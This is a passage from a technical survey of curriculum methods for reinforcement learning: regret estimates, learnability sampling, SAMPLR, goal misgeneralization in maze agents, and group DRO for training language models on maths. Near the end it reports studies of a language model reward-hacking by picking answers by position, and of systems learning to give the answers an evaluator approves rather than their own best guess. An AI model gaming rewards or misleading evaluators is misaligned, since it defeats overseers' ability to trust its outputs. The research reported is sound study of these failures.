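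One experiment used a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The adversary can show or hide the answer, and hiding it multiplies the reward of ±1 by ten. Guessing then has an expected return of about −9.7 and a regret of about 19.7, while regret never exceeds 2 when the answer is visible. Robust PLR therefore trained almost entirely with hidden answers. Robust PLR and ReMiDi both solved about one in 64 of those levels, the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent always pulled the correct lever, but robust PLR's agent had not learned to use the information.

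In another test, the adversary could make a simulated robot walk or demand an arbitrary action that the robot had no way of knowing. The table gives the average returns for walking without disturbances:

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Levels with irreducible regret can still be useful for training. When the adversary could blindfold the agent, robust PLR trained almost exclusively on blindfolded mazes. Its agent still solved many ordinary test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's agent did.

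Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They explain that a single policy can do well on every level in some of those benchmarks, and that existing methods don't measure regret accurately enough to pursue it so consistently. ReMiDi also has to know which histories could have occurred on earlier levels, which was easy to compute in these tests but may be impractical elsewhere.

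### Why common estimates favor solved levels

Replay methods such as PLR usually estimate regret in one of two ways. Both use the agent's value network, which predicts the return V(o_t) that the agent will collect from its observation at step t onward. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), the estimate behind robust PLR's maze results, subtracts these predictions from the agent's best past return. Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which the episode went better than predicted:

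$$\mathrm{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big),\qquad \mathrm{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\,0\Big).$$

Here δ_k is the prediction error at step k, which is the reward plus the discounted next prediction, minus the current prediction. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets how quickly the influence of later errors fades.

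Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1. If the agent always solves a level but the network predicts a return of 0.7, MaxMC is 0.3 and the true regret is zero. If the agent has never solved a solvable level and the network predicts 0.1, MaxMC is −0.1 and the true regret is 1. PVL has a similar bias against hard levels. Mead and colleagues point out that the agent tends to do worse than predicted on hard levels, and PVL counts only the moments when it does better.

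Rutherford and colleagues tested both estimates in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot with a laser range sensor drives around obstacles to a goal. Using the best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across the agent's success rates, from never solved to always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate and did not identify the levels that the agent solved only some of the time. PVL identified those levels weakly, but it was noisy and also gave high scores to many levels that the agent always solved. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network predicts poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

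The stored levels are stronger evidence than these weak correlations. Averaged over training, agents solved 84% to 85% of attempts on the levels in PLR's buffers and 94% to 97% on those in ACCEL's. By comparison, an agent trained by Rutherford and colleagues' own method solved 69% of attempts on random levels. The supposedly adversarial buffers were therefore probably easier than a random sample.

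The closest match in supervised learning is a poor benchmark, such as DoReMi's reference model or a specialist trained on too few examples. Either can give a wrong estimate of how much a model could improve. But a supervised learner's loss can be measured even on a case it gets completely wrong. An agent that has never reached the goal has no measure of the return that was available, so the estimate is least reliable on the hardest levels.

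### Training where the agent sometimes succeeds

Rutherford and colleagues replaced estimated regret with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The table compares it with true regret on a solvable level where success earns 1:

| Success rate p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0 |
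| True regret | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |

One justification is that p measures how often the agent has a success to learn from, while 1 − p measures how much it could still improve. In a simple model where one parameter θ determines the success rate through the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so a small change in θ has the largest effect on the success rate at p = 0.5.

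Labeled examples are different because they include the answer. If p is instead the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label, the slope of its logistic loss has magnitude 1 − p, which is largest at p = 0. Ordinary supervised training therefore has no counterpart to the learnability curve's zero at p = 0.

Rutherford and colleagues' algorithm, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), repeats three steps:

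1. Draw several thousand random levels and run the agent on each without training.
2. Compute p(1 − p) for each level and keep the highest-scoring ones, typically 100 to 1,000.
3. Train for a set number of updates (50 in JaxNav) on levels from this group, mixed with random levels in some environments, and then start again.

The extra runs add little time on a simulator that can process thousands of levels in parallel. Training in JaxNav took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomization and 84 for robust PLR.

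In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates on random solvable levels. But SFL did better than domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL in the CVaR test, which measures each agent on its own worst levels, over a wide range of cutoffs. With four robots, PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization, while SFL did better than all three. SFL also did best in the CVaR test in Minigrid, a standard set of mazes, although most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes used in earlier papers. SFL's advantage in Minigrid disappeared when the mazes had half as many walls.

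Rutherford and colleagues tested whether regret itself was at fault by training another agent in single-robot JaxNav, using the score 1 − p on levels known to be solvable. On those levels the score is close to true regret, and the agent performed as well as SFL. The same score did poorly when the adversary could also choose unsolvable levels. PLR and ACCEL also improved when they used learnability in place of MaxMC. The poor results therefore seem to come mostly from the estimates of regret.

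The shape of the learnability curve matters less than its being zero at success rates of 0 and 1. Giving the same score to every level that the agent solves sometimes, but not always, beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav and PLR in XLand-Minigrid, though by less than p(1 − p) did. A score that favored low success rates did about as well as p(1 − p) in JaxNav but struggled in XLand-Minigrid. One that favored high success rates did much worse in JaxNav but came closest to p(1 − p) in XLand-Minigrid. The standard p(1 − p) score was the safest choice across both environments.

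Learnability gives no weight to a solvable level that the agent has never solved, and it doesn't prevent stagnation in T-mazes. An agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the level gets the highest possible learnability, 0.25, although the agent has nothing left to learn. In the lever game, guessing gives a learnability of only 0.015, so sampling by learnability would mostly avoid the hidden levels. Whether learnability excludes levels where the agent can only guess depends on how often the guess is right. Rutherford and colleagues limit the method to deterministic environments where the agent either succeeds or fails. The generalized score in NCC removes the restriction to binary outcomes but not the restriction to deterministic environments.

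### Level scores proposed since 2025

Some recent work adopts learnability unchanged. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it because MaxMC and PVL track learnability poorly. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers it a viable alternative to regret for driving, where rewards mostly follow rare events such as a collision or reaching the destination. Other work, including *TRACED* (2025), still tries to improve the regret estimate.

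Mead and colleagues' estimate, maximised negative advantage, looks for moments when an episode took a turn for the worse. If the value predictions are exact and the environment is deterministic, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}\ \ge\ \max_{t}\Big\{\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V(s_t)\Big\}-V(s_0).$$

Suppose the predicted return is 0.5 at the start of a maze and 0.8 a few steps later, before the agent wanders off and fails. The agent could have repeated those first steps and continued from there, so a return of 0.8 was available (ignoring the discount), and its regret is at least 0.3. The score that Mead and colleagues use also depends on how badly the episode went afterward.

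This estimate improved both PLR and ACCEL in ordinary mazes. In mazes with a locked door and a key, PLR did extremely poorly with MaxMC or PVL and much better with the new estimate. SFL also did poorly there, so learnability's advantage over regret estimates in JaxNav doesn't carry over to every environment. Mead and colleagues suggest that a success rate measures only how an episode ended, not what the agent did along the way.

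*PACE* measures how much the agent would learn from a level. It makes a trial update to the policy, records how far the parameters moved, and discards the update. If the update is a single gradient step of size α, the expected improvement on that level is approximately

$$\Delta J\approx\frac{1}{\alpha}\lVert\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}\rVert^2.$$

In the logistic model above, this score is proportional to the square of p(1 − p), so it ranks levels exactly as learnability does. It also has the same problem with T-mazes. At p = 0.5, one T-maze pushes the parameter toward turning left and the other pushes it equally hard toward turning right. Both get the maximum score, but training on them equally leaves the parameter unchanged.

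On 12 hand-designed mazes, *PACE* had a success rate of 96.4%, averaged over the middle half of its results, compared with 80.8% for PLR, the strongest alternative tested. Its agents also solved 72.3% of mazes with 51 × 51 tiles. In the survival game Craftax, it scored 0.694 and robust PLR scored 0.618, but this result is less conclusive because the confidence intervals overlap widely. The comparison didn't include SFL, so it doesn't show whether measuring parameter changes works better than measuring success rates.

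### A curriculum that changes the odds

Even an accurate score can cause harm if levels differ in something the agent can't see. Suppose an agent bets on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A correct bet on heads pays 3, a correct bet on tails pays 10, and a wrong bet pays nothing. Always betting on heads earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average and always betting on tails earns 0.3 × 10 = 3, so tails is the better bet. If a curriculum makes heads come up 80% of the time, the averages become 2.4 for heads and 2 for tails. The agent learns to bet on heads and earns an average of 2.1 on the real coin instead of 3.

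An adversary that maximizes regret produces such distortions on its own. If the agent always bets on tails, the adversary chooses heads, where the regret is 3. Once the agent switches to heads, the adversary chooses tails, where the regret is 10. At equilibrium, the coin lands heads 10/13 of the time, about 77%, and the agent bets on tails with the same probability. That agent has the lowest possible worst-case regret, 2.3, but earns only about 2.8 on the real coin.

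Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. It does harm only when the agent can't work out the hidden fact θ from its history τ. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\theta\mid\tau)\ \propto\ P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta).$$

If the history is compatible with only one value of θ, the curriculum's frequencies P(θ) don't affect the agent's beliefs about θ, as long as that value has nonzero probability. For example, an agent that can see a wall doesn't need to know how common such walls are. If the history is compatible with several values, wrong frequencies give the agent wrong beliefs, and it may act on them.

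The same formula applies in supervised learning, with an input in place of the history. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the photographs with a water background show waterbirds. Giving the four groups equal weight lowers this to 50%, as the method intends, which does no harm when the bird's shape is clear. But if the bird is too blurred to recognize, the background is the best evidence available, and the reweighted model does not use it. Adaptive curricula have generally had less impact in supervised learning, and Jiang and colleagues leave the size of the effect there to future work. A classifier is also easier to correct, because adjusting its predicted probabilities can undo known changes to the label frequencies. By contrast, a hidden event in reinforcement learning can change everything the agent sees afterward.

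Jiang and colleagues built the bet into a game in which the agent kicks its way through up to eight locked rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time and carries a reward of 3, while the banana carries a reward of 10. Robust PLR switched back and forth between the two fruits during training and had the lowest returns of the three methods tested. Domain randomization kept the real odds for the fruit but rarely got the agent through the rooms, and its average return leveled off at about 1. The best method, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, let the curriculum control the rooms but always drew the correct fruit at the real odds.

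### Practicing rare events at their real odds

Naive grounding prevents the curriculum from concentrating on rare hidden events, even when the agent needs practice with them. For example, a self-driving car should learn to handle black ice without expecting it on every road. SAMPLR, Jiang and colleagues' extension of robust PLR, separates the situations in which the agent practices from the odds that it learns:

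1. Choose a level with high estimated regret, such as an unusually icy track.
2. At each step, use the history and the real frequencies to calculate how likely each hidden state is.
3. Draw a hidden state from these probabilities, load it into a second simulator, and let the agent act there.
4. Train the agent on the reward and next state from the second simulator, while the main episode continues on the chosen level.

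In the experiment, each track had its own probability of ice per tile, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which averages about 6%. After 20 tiles, five of them icy, the updated distribution is Beta(6, 30), which averages about 17%. The second simulator would then put ice on about one in six of the tiles ahead, regardless of the chosen track's true probability.

The table gives average returns on Formula One tracks, with ten training runs per method:

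| Ice on test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding at the real frequencies and did better on icier tracks, so practicing on ice did not make its agent too cautious. Robust PLR did worst in every row. Its agents encountered less ice in training than those trained by domain randomization, so too much ice does not explain the result. Jiang and colleagues suggest that tracks without ice allow higher returns and therefore higher regret. Their PVL score may also have contributed, because it is higher for episodes that go better than expected.

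SAMPLR requires a simulator that can return to an exact state, and the designer has to know or estimate the real frequencies. Training also took 42 hours instead of 24. Its theory assumes that every level possible in deployment keeps some probability during training. Beukman and colleagues point out that an adversary can break this assumption by choosing only levels with irreducible regret, as it does with the T-mazes.

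## Rare mazes that reveal a wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then lead to nearly the same behavior, so the reward hardly distinguishes between them. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, a mouse that learned the second goal will navigate skillfully to the corner instead of the cheese.

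*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed the problem in a similar maze and in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere.

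The success rate alone doesn't show which goal an agent has learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right still collected it in 59.13% of levels where the coin could be anywhere. But a simple program that moved and jumped to the right at random did only 3.63% worse, so the agent probably picked up most of its coins in passing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether an adversary that looks for high regret can prevent goal misgeneralization. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary should choose those mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

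### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by whether training on them can discourage the wrong goal. A level separates the goals by an amount C if some policy optimal for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. In a non-separating level, every policy optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the intended one, so training there never penalizes the wrong goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-separating. So is a maze where walls cut off the cheese, because every policy then earns zero.

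Separating levels resemble the minority groups in Waterbirds:

| | Waterbirds | Mouse in a maze |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner should use | Shape of the bird | Position of the cheese |
| Misleading shortcut | Background | Top-left corner |
| Common cases | Birds on their usual background | Cheese in the corner |
| Rare cases that expose the shortcut | Birds on the other background | Cheese elsewhere |

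Group DRO needs a label for each photograph's group, but an adversary that maximizes regret needs only an estimate of how much less the agent is earning than it could. Nobody has to specify the wrong goal or identify the levels that separate it from the intended one.

### What average return permits

Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β their share in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is small and β is large. As before, returns lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose average return is within the optimization slack ε of the best possible.

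The first theorem says that if α ≤ ε, training can accept a policy π that is optimal for the wrong goal in deployment and satisfies

$$J(\pi,\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon,\qquad J(\pi,\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\ <\ \max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C,$$

where Λ stands for a distribution over levels.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-separating levels, and at most 1 in separating levels because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

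Suppose 0.5% of the training mazes separate the goals and the slack is 1%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese 20 steps away is worth 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. If the cheese is always that far away in the separating mazes, a mouse that never collects it there loses an average of 0.005 × 0.98 = 0.0049 in training, which is less than half the slack. If every maze in deployment separates the goals, the same mouse loses 0.98.

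The theorem shows only that training may accept the wrong goal. Which of the acceptable policies an agent learns depends on the network, the observations and the training algorithm, none of which the theorem models.

### What minimax regret rules out

The second theorem shows that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable also comes within ε of the best possible return on every distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution.

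The proof relies on the agent being able to observe the whole level. One policy can then follow the best route in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. For any policy π that meets the condition,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\ \le\ \max_{\Lambda}\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\Lambda)\ \le\ 0+\varepsilon.$$

In the example, the mouse that ignores the cheese has a regret of 0.98 in a single separating maze, far above the permitted 0.01. The adversary can choose a separating maze every time, so it doesn't matter how rare such mazes are in training.

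The proof does not depend on the wrong goal, so the guarantee covers every kind of costly failure within the level space. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be an approximate minimax regret policy. Other training methods might find such a policy, but they would then also have approximately solved the minimax regret problem.

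If the adversary is imperfect but always chooses levels whose regret is within η of the highest, the bound grows from ε to ε + η. An adversary that never finds a separating maze could miss a regret of 0.98, which would make the guarantee almost useless.

Hidden information also weakens the guarantee, by up to the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst case and the unavoidable regret in deployment. In the T-maze example, that difference is 1, which is more than the best return in an ordinary maze, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' can address this.

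### How much depends on imperfect training

The two theorems contrast only if there is some optimization slack. Without it, a policy that maximizes average return is also optimal in every level that has a nonzero probability in training. The mouse that ignores the cheese would lose 0.0049 on average, so training would eliminate it.

With a slack of only 0.1%, the average-return criterion rules out a mouse that ignores the cheese in all the separating mazes, but still allows one that ignores it in about a fifth of them.

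Using the same ε in both theorems makes minimax regret look somewhat better than it is, because a slack of ε is a much stricter standard for the worst case than for the average. To guarantee an average loss of at most 1% in separating levels that make up 0.5% of training, average return needs a slack 200 times smaller, or 0.005%. The second theorem assumes that training can reach the stricter standard, but whether it can is an empirical question.

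Group DRO also depends on imperfect training, because its adversary has no influence once the network fits every training example, as happened on CelebA. But an agent that rarely encounters separating mazes still fails them, so its regret on those mazes is high and the adversary can use it.

A model with zero training loss can still fail on new photographs, but an agent with zero regret over an entire space of mazes will not fail in deployment, as long as the deployment mazes belong to that space.

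### Three environments with a built-in shortcut

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on 13 × 13 grids. Each environment has one generator that produces mostly separating levels and another that produces mostly non-separating levels.

| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Reach the cheese | Reach the cheese | Open chests |
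| Wrong goal | Reach the top-left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys |
| Non-separating levels | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on the dish | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Separating levels | Cheese anywhere | Cheese and dish placed independently | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the third environment, each chest uses up one key, so collecting keys eagerly is close to the best strategy when they are scarce. But with ten keys and three chests, a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting seven it can't use. The boundary between mazes that reveal the wrong goal and those that don't is less sharp than in the cheese mazes, because an efficient route sometimes passes extra keys.

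The share of separating levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The researchers trained agents with domain randomization, robust PLR (which replays high-regret levels) and ACCEL (which also edits them). In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but not the cheese or the dish. They could also move individual keys and chests but not change how many there were. ACCEL could therefore make variations of a separating level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

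Both adversaries used two estimates of regret. The practical estimate, which is closely related to MaxMC, is the agent's best past return minus its current average return. The exact one replaces the best past return with the true maximum, which a program computes from the map. In the cheese mazes, this takes only a shortest-path calculation. In Keys and Chests, the program compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

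### How rare the separating levels could be

Agents trained with domain randomization needed about 10% separating levels to learn the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With smaller shares, they still did well in ordinary levels, but in separating levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. They had learned to navigate but pursued the wrong goal. In earlier experiments on CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2% of the levels was enough, and this was the smallest nonzero share tested.

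In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of mazes were separating mazes, and some did so with even fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust, performing well in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Robust PLR with the practical estimate was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods.

The buffers help explain these results. Except in Keys and Chests with the practical estimate, the adversary chose separating levels more often than the random generator produced them. How much it could increase their share depended on how many it found. With the listed settings, robust PLR draws roughly three million random mazes over 200 million training steps. If 0.1% of these separate the goals, there are about 3,000 separating mazes, enough to fill most of a 4,096-maze buffer. If only 0.001% do,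 there are about 30. Robust PLR can replay those 30, while ACCEL can turn them into thousands of similar mazes.

Another experiment used a version of ACCEL in which each edit ended by placing the cheese at random with probability α and otherwise returning it to the corner. At α = 1%, 99% of the edited copies of a separating maze would therefore have the cheese back in the corner. This version did worse than the main one, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues had predicted.

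In one test, regret-based training sometimes produced agents that found cheese throughout the maze, even though every separating maze in training had the cheese in a small square around the corner. Domain randomization did badly for every size of the square. But some regret-trained agents still failed at particular cheese positions when the researchers tested them in 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was.

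Longer training helped domain randomization a little. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% separating mazes, its agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps, which is expected if more training reduces the slack. When separating mazes were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps didn't make domain randomization as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long as domain randomization for the same number of steps (80 minutes compared with 40 in the cheese mazes), so the extra time spent finding levels doesn't explain the difference.

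When the researchers scored mazes by negative return instead of regret in robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL, the resulting agents failed even in ordinary mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the buffer for most training shares, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes that the generator produced.

### Worse than random in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomization, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute to bias in the estimate. An agent in a level with ten chests can easily open some by chance, so its best past return is a reasonable estimate of the maximum possible return. In a level with only three chests, the agent may never have come close to that maximum.

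The figures below are invented and ignore the discount on later rewards. The best possible return is 3 in both levels because either the keys or the chests run out after three.

| Level | Best possible | Agent's best so far | Current average | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

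The adversary ranks the first level higher, although the second has more than four times the regret. ACCEL then makes similar copies of the first level. Copying levels helped when the estimates were good, but here it appears to have made ACCEL more vulnerable to this bias than robust PLR.

With exact regret, ACCEL learned the intended goal in this environment too, so the editing did not cause the failure. But computing exact regret requires a program that can already solve every level, and such a program is rarely available for tasks where one would want to train an agent.

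Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic about larger systems because a more capable system should also make a better adversary. That argument applies most directly to a learned level generator, but the adversaries in these experiments search by random sampling and random edits, which don't improve as the agent does. The agent's best past return can become a better benchmark, but only if the agent sometimes finds the intended behavior in levels that reveal a wrong goal.

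### Why an agent prefers one goal to another

The observations in Cheese on a Dish were designed to favor the wrong goal. The mouse received six identical maps of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used only one dish map, every method was fairly robust, even with few separating mazes. Adding dish maps made domain randomization much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish, but hardly affected the regret-based methods. The adversary chose separating mazes at about the same rate however many maps there were, because the regret of missing the cheese doesn't depend on how prominent the dish is.

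Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in small mazes, some with a single target and others with one target and then a second. They let the agents choose between pairs of objects in 276 kinds of test environment. Using a single score for each object, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. The agents' choices in unfamiliar situations were therefore fairly consistent, though training did not require this.

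Shape usually influenced the agent's choices more than color, which fits the known tendencies of its type of image network. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent learned to value the new feature less. For example, an agent that already values red learns less about the diamond shape when red diamonds become the target.

This suggests that if an adversary finds separating levels late in training, it may have to overcome an established preference for the corner. But the comparison is indirect because Brown and Young changed the target between stages, while the mouse is rewarded for cheese throughout. The effect of order also seems modest, since a model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it. Each agent trained only once, and Brown and Young did not test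 regret-based curricula.

### When no training level separates the goals

Both the theory and the experiments assume that training can reach separating levels. If the generator produces none, neither robust PLR nor the main version of ACCEL can add any.

When its editor could create separating levels, ACCEL learned the intended goal even with none in the training distribution. In the cheese environments, the editor finished each set of edits by placing the cheese at random, which usually produced a separating level. In Keys and Chests, it chose at random whether to make keys or chests scarce. With this editor, ACCEL worked with both estimates of regret, including the practical one that had failed in Keys and Chests.

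This result is less impressive than it may seem, because the editor varied the feature that distinguished the two goals. The adversary didn't have to search a large space of possible changes to discover that the position of the cheese mattered. A designer who doesn't suspect the shortcut might build an editor that moves walls and starting points but leaves the cheese where it is. An editor that varies many features could avoid this problem, but levels that separate the two goals might then be rare again.

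Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies on every training distribution but lead to very different behavior elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a training method can produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it can produce one with the wrong goal. Reweighting the distributions doesn't help, because agents with either goal still perform optimally under any mixture of them. The reward doesn't favor the intended goal, though the learner's own tendencies may.

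*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar failure in a language model. The correct answer to every question in its biased training set was A, and the model learned to choose answers by their position. A question whose correct answer is B would correspond to a maze with the cheese away from the corner. Without such questions, "choose A" would earn full reward no matter how an adversary changed the frequency of each question.

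If designers can't create separating levels before deployment, they need another source of information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work in which an agent detects an unfamiliar situation and accepts a penalty to ask an expert what to do.

### When the reward is wrong in rare levels

The other main assumption is that separating levels have the correct reward. Suppose a programming error gives the mouse the full reward for reaching either the cheese or the corner. Going to the corner then has almost no regret, so the adversary gains little by choosing the mazes that would expose the wrong goal.

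An error that rewards only the corner is worse. A mouse that correctly goes to the cheese would then have high measured regret, so the adversary would replay those mazes until the mouse learned to ignore the cheese. Under domain randomization, the same error in 0.5% of the mazes might have little effect, but regret-based training would make those mazes a large part of the curriculum.

Subtracting the best achievable return protects against random noise but not against a consistent mistake in the reward, because the agent can learn to exploit the mistake and reduce its measured regret to zero. Friedl and colleagues prove a related result for question-answering systems. If systems can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, every optimal system gives the answers the evaluator would approve, even when they differ from the system's own best guess.

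Learning the reward from data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned reward can have a low average error on its training data and still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because the data distribution changes as the policy improves. An adversary that selects unusual levels changes the distribution further, so it could easily lead the agent to places where the learned reward is least reliable.

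Some settings provide no reward in the separating levels. In the *CoinRun* setup, the agent gets no reward in levels where the coin is away from the right-hand end, so an adversary can't measure regret there, however many of these levels it generates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behavior despite that uncertainty.

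## Group DRO in reinforcement learning for language models

Language models now learn mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a process of trial and error much like the one used to train agents in mazes. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Problems take the place of levels, and researchers usually draw them uniformly, as in domain randomization. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead let an adversary modeled on group DRO set how much each problem counts.

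Their method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each attempt only against other attempts at the same problem. For n attempts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of attempt j is

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{\sigma+\varepsilon},$$

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the n rewards and ε is a tiny constant. Training raises the probability of attempts with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. If one of four attempts is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

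### Groups that change as the model learns

Prompt-GDRO, the first of two methods in the paper, groups problems by the model's recent success on them. Each time a problem comes up, the algorithm records whether at least one of eight attempts was correct. It averages the recent records and assigns the problem to one of ten bins, from bin 0 (below 10%) to bin 9 (90% or more). A problem changes bins only when its average passes a bin boundary by a set margin, so that chance results don't keep moving it back and forth.

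These averages are rough because each of the 14,100 problems comes up only about 18 times in a full run of 1,000 steps, with 256 problems per step. After coming up once, a problem can only be in bin 0 or bin 9.

At each step, the algorithm sets the weights as follows:

1. Average the training loss over the problems in each bin.
2. Divide this average by the bin's share of the batch, so that rare bins can compete with common ones.
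3. Update the bin's running score S, giving the new value a weight of 12% and the old score 88%.
4. Multiply the advantages of the bin's problems by exp(0.65 × S), up to a cap of 15.

This is group DRO's exponential rule, except that scores fade instead of accumulating. The frequency correction in step 2 seems too strong, because an average loss doesn't depend on how many problems a bin contains. Suppose two bins make up 50% and 5% of the batch and both have an average loss of 0.1. Dividing by the shares gives scores of 0.2 and 2, so the rare bin gets about three times the weight of the common one, although its problems are no harder.

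However, the weights affect the model less than they would in group DRO, because problems still come up at their natural frequency. If 1% of the problems have a weight of 15 and the rest have a weight of 1, the rare problems account for about 13% of the weighted total. In group DRO, where the normalized weights alone determine each group's influence, the same problems would account for 94%.

### Gains on the benchmarks

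Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them mostly on mathematics. The table shows pass@8, the percentage of test problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts, with the relative gain over GRPO in brackets. Rollout-GDRO, the second method, changes the number of attempts per problem.

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
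|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.74 | 55.68 (+9.74%) | 56.14 (+10.64%) |
| 4B | 56.31 | 63.70 (+13.13%) | 62.27 (+10.59%) |
| 8B | 62.04 | 67.60 (+8.96%) | 67.75 (+9.20%) |

Prompt-GDRO's gains are 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. The single-attempt success rate also rose, but unevenly. For the smallest model, it went from 50.6% to 63.2% on the MATH 500 benchmark and stayed at 14.6% on Minerva.

Each result comes from the best checkpoint of a run, and Panaganti and colleagues report no variation between runs. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompt optimization, points out that the best of several noisy measurements shows a gain even when nothing has improved. The GRPO results also come from the best checkpoints, so this bias should partly cancel out, but the size of the gains is still uncertain.

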